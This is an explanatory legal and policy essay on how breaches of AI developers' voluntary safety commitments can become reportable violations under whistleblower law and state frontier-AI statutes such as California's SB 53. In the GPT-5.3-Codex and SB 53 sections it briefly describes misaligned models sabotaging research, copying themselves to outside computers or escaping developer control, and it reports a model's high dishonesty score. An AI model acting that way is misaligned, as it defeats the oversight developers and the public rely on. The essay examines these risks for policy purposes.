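# Turning Breaches of Voluntary AI Safety Commitments into Legally Reportable Violations

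## Why breaking a safety promise is usually not a reportable violation

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise about safety that no law requires an AI developer to make. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made many such promises to governments, at international summits and in their own policies. An employee who tells a regulator that the company has broken one often has no protection from dismissal. In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, and most whistleblower laws forbid dismissal only when the worker has reported a breach of law. Breaking a voluntary promise is not in itself a breach of law.

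### What the companies promised

Companies made the first large set of promises in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts "red-team" their models, which means attacking them in search of dangerous behavior. They also promised to guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to publish reports on the abilities and limits of major new models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended them to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

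In May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu and South Korea's Samsung, made a more demanding set of promises at a summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, commits each company to publishing a safety framework and setting thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. Each company promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The text also allows the companies' approaches to "evolve", provided the companies explain the changes publicly.

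Anthropic and OpenAI already had frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' published accounts of how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* compares such policies to the early stages of aviation safety, when company practice grew into industry standards and then gradually into law.

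Until that last step happens, a company that falls short faces no legal penalty under the commitments themselves. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen White House signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using information the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

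A zero score means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements private. The scores therefore don't prove that anyone broke a promise, but they do suggest how little outsiders can find out, which is a large part of why employees matter here.

Some shortfalls become public. Four developers had agreed at an earlier summit, at Bletchley Park in England, to open their systems to government testing before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that three had not yet given that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This may have been a delay rather than a refusal, but the agreement was voluntary in either case.

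### Why protection follows illegality

A whistleblower, in the ordinary legal sense, is someone (generally an employee) who reports wrongdoing inside an organization. Retaliation is an employer's punishment for the report. Dismissal is the obvious form, but *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) also counts punitive transfers, harassment, withheld promotions and threats of any of these.

No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in the United States. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and subjects, such as railroads and food safety, and the states have added their own. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls California Labor Code section 1102.5 the most important existing protection for employees of frontier AI companies, most of which are headquartered in the state. The section, as published on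 FindLaw, forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee who tells a government agency, or certain people inside the company, about something she has "reasonable cause to believe" is a breach of a statute, rule or regulation. Neither a company's own safety policy nor a pledge to the White House is a statute or regulation.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity" while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked losing nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection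 Right On Its First Try*), but the law had offered him little help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that the state's governor appointed to advise on AI, describes the same gap. It gives the example of a developer releasing a model without following its own safety protocol, which "may not violate any existing laws".

Trade secret law adds to the risk for an employee who reports a skipped safety test, because the report will probably have to reveal confidential information. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity for confidential disclosures to officials or to a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Without a suspected violation, the employee could be sued as well as fired.

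Some laws are exceptions and protect workers who raise concerns about danger even if no law has been broken. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. Federal civil servants have a similar protection, and railroad workers may report hazardous conditions. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that a bipartisan group of senators introduced in 2025, would extend this kind of protection to AI companies nationwide, but Sayidali, Ganz and Koch were still describing such protections as proposals in August 2026. In October, Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced another federal bill, which would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the jurisdiction of the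 Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency.

The existing exceptions all depend on how serious the danger is, not on whether a company made a promise, and there is an argument for keeping it that way. A draft of the California report seemed to suggest protecting employees who report risky conduct that also violates company policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected that such a rule would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, since a company with no policy could not violate one. This is a reasonable objection to any law that attaches consequences to voluntary promises, but it is weaker where the law also requires companies to publish a framework.

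### A promise, a legal duty and a protected disclosure

Promises, legal duties and protected disclosures are easy to confuse. A promise is something the company said it would do. A legal duty is something a statute or regulation requires it to do. A protected disclosure is a report that the employer cannot legally punish someone for making.

A promise, a legal duty, and a protected disclosure can each exist without the others. The White House signatories promised to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who find flaws in their systems (or to include AI in their existing bounty programs), but that promise created no duty under any statute. Employers must obey workplace safety rules they never promised to follow. An employee can make a protected disclosure about a company that broke no law, because the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe it did. And an employee who gives a newspaper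 solid proof of a crime has exposed a breach of a legal duty but has not made a protected disclosure under section 1102.5, which does not list newspapers among the recipients.

For a broken promise to protect the person who reports it, six things have to be true:

1. The company made a promise that covers the case.
2. A law attaches to the promise, either by requiring the company to keep it or by forbidding false statements about it.
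3. Something that the company did or said fell short.
4. The employee reasonably believes so.
5. The report went to a recipient that the law names.
6. The remedy for retaliation is strong enough to deter it.

The condition about remedies is a practical one. An employee can win in court and still have had a protection that deterred nobody.

### The skipped test

Suppose an evaluator at a California developer checks whether new models can help someone make biological weapons. Her company has promised that outside experts will test its models before release. Shortly after a launch, she learns from the project's records that managers cancelled the outside test to keep the release date. She reports this, and a month later the company fires her.

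The company may not have promised this particular test. The fact sheet of July 2023, which AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), commits the signatories to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", without qualification. The detailed text covers only major public releases of models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. For the companies that joined in September, as Wang and colleagues point out, the comparison is instead with the company's own most advanced model. A smaller and cheaper version of an old model may therefore fall outside the commitment.

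If the model is the new flagship, the promise applies. But if the promise appears only in the White House commitments, no statute obliged the company to keep it. The Institute for Law & AI considered a more extreme case, in which a company releases a model even though its own tests show that the model can give effective help with bioweapons. The institute concluded that Section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who reported the release unless the release broke some law. California has since passed SB 53, which makes it a violation of state law for a large frontier developer not to comply with its own published framework. Whether the evaluator is protected may now depend on whether the promise about outside testing appears in the company's framework or only in a blog post.

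If the company publicly stated that the test took place, she would have something else to report. But until recently, even a false statement about safety was not clearly illegal. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagined a company that misrepresents its test results after finding that its model can plan devastating cyberattacks. They thought a prosecutor might find a viable charge after a disaster, but called the illegality of the conduct "at the very least highly uncertain".

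The evaluator could also be wrong about the facts. Perhaps a government institute tested the model under an agreement she didn't know about, and the company kept its promise. She would not lose protection for that mistake alone if the records gave her good grounds to think the test never happened. But section 1102.5 requires reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation, so being certain that managers cancelled the test will not help her much if she cannot connect the test to any legal requirement.

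The employee must also have told the right person. Section 1102.5 covers reports to a government agency or to her own manager, but not a post on social media, even an accurate one.

An employer that violates section 1102.5 owes a civil penalty of at most $10,000 per employee for each violation. That maximum is 0.002% of $500 million, the yearly revenue at which SB 53's duties for large developers begin. It is also slightly less than one week's pay for the median engineer at Anthropic, whose total pay Ganz and Koch put at about $557,000 a year, based on self-reported data. The employee can also sue for damages, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* names such lawsuits as a possible deterrent where the fine is plainly too small to be one. But roughly half of the Anthropic engineer's pay is equity, which whistleblower statutes do not expressly cover, though Ganz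 and Koch think courts would probably let employees recover it. An employee on a work visa who loses her job may also have to leave the country before the case is over.

She would also have to deal with the company's account of why it fired her. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues cite the case because almost nobody could prove it was retaliation, and they think the remaining staff will have drawn their own conclusions.

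### Laws that can attach to a promise

State AI laws such as SB 53 require large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks and forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Securities law forbids false statements that would matter to a reasonable investor. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says that employees of publicly traded companies who report such statements may be protected under the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims to customers, and the full title of the law firm Kelley Drye's July 2023 commentary, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, calls the White House commitments enforceable by the FTC. Promises made to a government can fall under the rules on public contracts and on false statements to officials. In the European Union, a developer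 can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that it meets binding duties under the AI Act.

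## State laws that bind developers to their own safety frameworks

Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The requirement comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they are following their frameworks. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

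Both violations depend on how the law defines developers and catastrophic risk. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

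### The duty to follow the framework

Section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The words "comply with" turn a company policy into a legal obligation. The official summary at the head of the bill omits these words, but the operative text includes them. Section 22757.15 lists failure to comply with the framework among the violations that carry a penalty.

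The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company would consider a model dangerous, the safeguards it applies at those thresholds, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The company has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the law sets no minimum standard for any. For example, a company could apparently satisfy the requirement on outside evaluators by explaining that it rarely uses them.

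The legal duty therefore differs from one company to the next, and a company with a demanding framework has more ways to break the law than a company with a less demanding one. Bullock and Arnold raised a stronger form of this objection to the draft California report. A large developer can no longer avoid the duty by having no policy, but it can still promise less. Anthropic, by contrast, supported the bill. In a letter reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the company warned that without a law, labs could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete. Both arguments could be right, since the law stops a company from abandoning its framework but not from weakening it. A developer that makes a material change only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30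 days.

The evaluator whose managers cancelled an outside bioweapons test can now report a violation of state law if the company's framework commits it to outside testing of every new flagship model before release. Her case is much weaker if the framework only requires outside testing "where appropriate". A public dispute in 2026 over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was about how to read a roughly similar condition.

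The framework duty has no exception for honest mistakes, so a company that misses a promised test has failed to comply even if it sincerely believed it had run them all. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked the legislature to focus enforcement on material failures and to give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law does neither, although the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

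However, SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as a company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. If a company publishes a document that also covers child safety or political bias, those chapters probably fall outside the duty to follow the framework.

### The ban on false statements

Section 22757.12(e) forbids any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it handles that risk. It also forbids a large frontier developer from making such a statement about its implementation of, or compliance with, its own safety framework. The California attorney general would have to prove any violation.

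A developer must have made a statement, so silence does not qualify. The text does not limit the medium or the audience, so a system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), a blog post and testimony to a legislature all seem to qualify. An accurate statement can still mislead if it leaves out the most important fact. A large developer also cannot stay silent on some matters, because when it releases a new model it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

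A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers is outside the ban, however much harm it does, because that harm does not come from a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The definition also excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in much the same form, and risks from lawful federal government activity.

The statement must be materially false or misleading, but SB 53 does not define "materially". Under securities law, information is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor, but SB 53 does not specify a comparable person. The California Legislature found that the government and the public need timely and accurate information, which suggests that a court might consider what would matter to a reasonable official or member of the public. A wrong date for a safety test would probably not be material, but a claim that the test found nothing dangerous when it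 had would almost certainly be.

The attorney general does not have to show that anyone relied on the statement or that it caused harm. The ban itself does not require intent to deceive, but the company's state of mind still matters because of an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

The exception covers a false statement only if it was reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a safety director announces that her team has completed all the promised tests because the project tracker lists them as complete. If the tracker is wrong, the exception probably still covers her statement. If two engineers had told her that week that the tracker was unreliable, she may still have spoken in good faith, but relying on it was hardly reasonable. A company could also make a claim that seems reasonable but isn't in good faith, by citing a respectable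 study that its own staff privately know to be wrong.

An employee's internal warning can therefore change the company's legal position. A false sentence in a system card may be an excusable error if nobody has objected to it, but the company will find it much harder to argue that publishing it was reasonable once the person who ran the test has objected in writing. SB 53 does not specify what happens when the person who wrote the statement believed it but someone on another team knew it was false, which must be fairly common in a company of several thousand people.

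It is also unclear who has to prove good faith, which could decide a case in which nobody kept good records. The Assembly committee described the exception as clarifying what counts as a false or misleading statement, which suggests that the attorney general must prove the developer lacked good faith. The enacted wording, "This subdivision does not apply", reads more like a defense that the developer has to establish.

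### One violation without the other

The cancelled bioweapons test can produce either violation, both or neither.

A company can violate the duty to follow its framework, the ban on false statements about its management of catastrophic risk, or both. Suppose the framework promises an outside test and managers cancel it. If the system card accurately reports that no outside evaluators were involved, the company has violated only the framework duty. If the card falsely reports that the test took place, the company has committed both violations. If the framework does not promise an outside test, but the card falsely reports that outside experts examined the model and found little danger, the company has violated only the ban on false statements.

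If the promise appears only in a blog post and the company quietly drops the test, it has probably committed neither violation. A court might make an exception if it read SB 53 like ordinary fraud law, which treats a promise made with no intention of keeping it as a false statement about the speaker's present intentions. But the evaluator would then need evidence of what her managers intended when they published the post, and her testing records are unlikely to contain any.

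### Penalties and what the legislature weakened

A large frontier developer that commits either violation faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That maximum is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer, and the leading AI companies earn far more than the threshold. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so a developer that skips the same test for three models might face one penalty or three.

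SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but section 22757.15 penalizes only large developers. A false statement by a smaller developer, such as one with $50 million in revenue, is still a violation. An employee who reports it may therefore be protected, because SB 53 protects certain reports of violations by any frontier developer.

The legislature made the bill less strict in response to opponents, according to the Assembly committee's analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million, and added the good-faith exception. The trade groups still called $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error".

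The predecessor bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed much larger penalties. If a violation led to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for repeat offenses. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximum for a first offense would have been $10 million.

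The good-faith exception probably matters more to an employee than the lower penalty, because it means that some false statements are not violations.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher law than California's. The version that passed the legislature in 2025 carried penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency requirements and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul made her approval conditional on an amendment, which became law in March 2026. IAPP's *The new frontier* says the amendment brought New York "neatly into alignment with California". Hochul's announcement of the deal gave the new maximums as $1 million and $3 million, and listed false statements among the grounds on which the state attorney general could sue.

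Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Dunne (2026) writes that the three laws appear to be intentionally coordinated, with shared definitions and core duties. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, compared the laws in July 2026 and treats the commitments in a developer's framework as legally binding under all three.

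| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amended March 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Maximum fine for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Similar to California's, according to METR |
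| False statements | Banned, with a good-faith exception | Attorney general can sue | $1,000 a day for false information in a required state filing |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

Of these laws, only California's is in force in December 2026, which matters to anyone considering a report now. Ignoring a framework will not violate the RAISE Act until January 2027, or the corresponding Illinois duty until January 2028.

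The state filing in the table is a disclosure statement that a large developer must submit before operating a frontier model in Illinois. The fine for false information applies only to this filing. METR describes the Illinois law as otherwise quite similar to California's.

The largest difference is that, from 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third-party auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the Illinois framework and reporting requirements. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but can insist on security measures such as having the auditor read them on the developer's premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any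 material departures from the requirements, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Once the developer has the report, it has 30 days to release a summary and a redacted version to the public. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

METR points out that this is an audit of procedure. The auditor checks whether the company wrote, published and followed a framework, but not whether its models are safe. A company with a weak framework could pass every year. The audit should still help detect the kind of violation that is hardest to see from outside, because an auditor with access to the records has a fair chance of noticing that a promised test never took place. An employee who reports the skipped test would then have some independent support.

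California dropped its own audit requirement but has since enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). On November 18, 2026, Newsom proposed going further. His plan includes mandatory outside oversight and baseline safety standards for developers (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Baseline standards would be a change of approach, since a company could then break the law by having an inadequate policy as well as by ignoring an adequate one.

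Others think the present approach is about right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which John Bailey wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the three laws and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

### The ban applied to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

A disagreement between METR and Anthropic shows how hard it could be to prove that a developer made a false statement, even with unusually good evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models that addressed, among other things, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters because models that help build their successors could become dangerous faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic wrote that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster. Benzinga's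 *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company also said it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

METR, which had access to a private version of the report and other internal data, published its conclusions in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up just below a factor of two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and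 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was assessing the evidence about AI research, and a disagreement about that evidence does not establish a violation of SB 53. If the attorney general brought a case, some elements would be easy to prove, since Anthropic is a large frontier developer and a published risk report is a statement.

It is less clear whether the law covers the sentence's subject. The definition of catastrophic risk does not mention faster research. The attorney general would have to connect faster research to a listed danger, such as a model escaping its developer's control, or argue that the sentence was about how Anthropic managed such a danger. A better argument might be that the sentence was about how Anthropic implemented its framework, since it was relevant to whether the models had reached a threshold. Anthropic could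 answer that an estimate of research speed is not about any of these subjects.

The attorney general would find it even harder to prove the sentence false, because "not yet by a factor of 2" was literally correct if the true figure was 1.97. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's November estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, had a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. That estimate also covered a later period and measured the models' progress, which isn't quite the same as the speed of the company's research. It would be easier to argue that the sentence was misleading, because the public version left out a doubt that the company had expressed in private.

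To show materiality, the attorney general could argue that readers needed to know the company might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic could reply that METR agreed catastrophic risk was low, which was the more important point, and that nobody would have acted differently on reading "roughly two".

Anthropic could also invoke the good-faith exception, pointing out that it gave METR the private version, doubts included, which suggests it did not mean to hide them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports this defense by acknowledging that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both organizations were very uncertain. The attorney general might answer that the exception also requires the statement to be reasonable, and that a company that thinks it may have passed a factor of two has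 little reason to leave that out. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already concluded that Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. The claim could still be true, but a developer that has received this criticism has more reason to state its doubts the next time.

On the public evidence, Anthropic's answers look stronger, but few outsiders could test them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In documents that SB 53 requires a company to publish, the company may make redactions to protect trade secrets, but it must describe and justify them and keep the unredacted information for five years. The attorney general might therefore be able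 to see the unredacted evidence if somebody gave the office a reason to look.

### The free speech objection

The First Amendment protects companies, and a developer accused of a false statement might argue that California is punishing it for joining a public debate. The closest precedent is *Nike v. Kasky*. In the 1990s critics accused Nike of tolerating abusive conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university officials. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued under the state's consumer protection laws, alleging that some of these statements were false.

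The parties disputed whether Nike's statements were commercial speech or speech on public issues. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets limited protection, and a state may ban it if it is false or misleading. Speech on public issues gets much more protection, including some for honest errors. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that Nike's statements were commercial, because a business was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in 2003 without settling the question, and Nike later settled for $1.5 million. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented from the dismissal, thought Nike would probably have won, partly because California allowed private people to sue even if the statements had not harmed them.

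The California ruling helps the state, but the federal question remains open. A developer could also argue that its case is stronger than Nike's. Statements about catastrophic risk are often forecasts about disputed science, and they contribute to a debate about how governments should regulate AI. If companies fear a penalty whenever an outside evaluator disagrees with them, they may publish less.

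SB 53 avoids much of what troubled Breyer. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so a private critic cannot use it to continue a political argument in court. The false statement must be material, and the law excuses a company that spoke honestly and reasonably. This good-faith exception makes the ban harder to enforce but easier to defend in court. The exception may still not be enough if a court treats these statements as fully protected speech. SB 53 can penalize a company that was merely careless, while a public official who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

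Developers could also object that requiring them to publish a framework compels speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought the law probably compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. California could answer that SB 53 requires a developer to publish facts about its own safety procedures, and that most large developers were already publishing such facts. The duty to follow a framework would be easier to defend than the duty to publish one, because cancelling a safety test is conduct rather than speech.

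### Federal preemption

Congress can override state laws on AI, a power known as preemption. Under section 5(e) of SB 53, the act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. By mid-November 2026, Congress had passed no law that preempted the three state acts.

The Trump administration opposed state AI laws in an executive order of December 11, 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge them and made some federal broadband funding depend on states' alignment with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the laws remain in effect unless Congress or a court intervenes.

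Several proposals for a federal law would keep much of what the states require. OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes as writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempting the states. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, contains provisions on frontier models that closely follow the state laws. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the draft also provides for independent organizations to audit developers. The bill's prospects were uncertain, partly because preemption is contentious.

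The disagreement continued after the November 2026 elections. In October, Londono (2026) had argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that any federal framework must preempt state law because differing state rules are costly and confusing. In November, Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress wanted heavier regulation, but that their bills would have to survive a possible presidential veto.

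The details of a federal law would matter more to employees than whether one passes. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, covers violations of both federal and state law. If Congress required developers to follow their frameworks, a California employee could report a breach as a federal violation, unless Congress also displaced the state's whistleblower protections. If Congress instead required only publication and preempted state law, cancelling a safety test promised in a framework would again be a broken promise rather than a legal violation.

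## Vague promises, company discretion and rewritten frameworks

A company can only break a promise that is specific enough to test. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI published a framework that ruled out releasing any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher is a critic who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. But because the limit was numerical, xAI could dispute little except whether it applied. Most framework clauses give a company much more room to argue.

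### Three kinds of promise

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 and names it as its framework under SB 53. The document contains fixed duties, duties that depend on the company's judgment, and aspirations.

The testing clause imposes a fixed duty. Before deployment, the models it covers "undergo a suite of scalable evaluations", which are automated tests that estimate whether a model has reached a new level of danger. OpenAI chooses the tests, but it can't skip them. An employee with records showing that a model was deployed untested can prove a breach without proving that the model was dangerous. OpenAI wrote this clause, like many others, as a description of its practice rather than a promise, but that probably makes no legal difference because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its framework.

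The clause on release decisions depends on OpenAI's judgment. If the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds "acceptable risk levels", OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has reduced the risk further. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it decides whether a model has reached a danger threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An employee who thinks the risk is too high may just be disagreeing with her employer. She has a breach to report if the company found the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway, or if nobody made the judgment at all. OpenAI also promises to document why it considers the risks acceptable, and it would be much easier to prove that this document is missing than that the judgment was bad.

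OpenAI also "commits to ensuring" that its framework is "state-of-the-art". This is worded as a commitment, but it is an aspiration, because nobody could identify the day OpenAI broke it. Courts call similar language puffery in investor cases.

Many clauses mix these kinds. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The duty to evaluate is fixed, but deciding whether an update triggers it takes judgment. In February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. That is a material increase on any ordinary reading. Gallagher reports that Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations covered the update, and then that it had carried out additional ones. An employee with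 access to the test records could check whether Google had carried out the additional evaluations.

Some clauses promise nothing, such as OpenAI's statement that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". That would not help the evaluator whose managers cancelled an outside bioweapons test. OpenAI's older and more detailed *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does promise outside evaluation, but only if the company thinks a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

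### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a rating for models that could, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable but could not rule it out.

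A table in the Preparedness Framework sets out the consequences of each rating. For a High cyber rating, the safeguards column calls for tighter security and protections against misuse by customers. It also calls for safeguards "against misalignment" when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. If it is also skilled at hacking, it might defeat the controls meant to stop it.

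In the neighboring column, which describes the risk, OpenAI wrote that models able to bypass its controls, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction), could undermine its ability to manage all other risks. The safeguards column does not mention long-range autonomy, and the dispute is about whether that condition limits it too.

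OpenAI was monitoring internal use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. A note in the system card explained that OpenAI had gone ahead because it had "recently realized" that its wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every model rated High for cyber needed the misalignment safeguards. It said it had intended to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence that this one did.

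Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore California law. The group argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53, and that substitute tests and its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group that oversees the framework, had found no long-range autonomy.

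OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework, under which the company is supposed to choose safeguards by working out how a risk could arise. If a model can't act alone for long, safeguards against a rogue model may be of little use. But purpose is not the only consideration.

The critics' reading fits the text better. No entry in the safeguards column mentions autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims it can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI was supposed to demonstrate the lack of autonomy in a safeguards report, not use it as a reason to skip the report.

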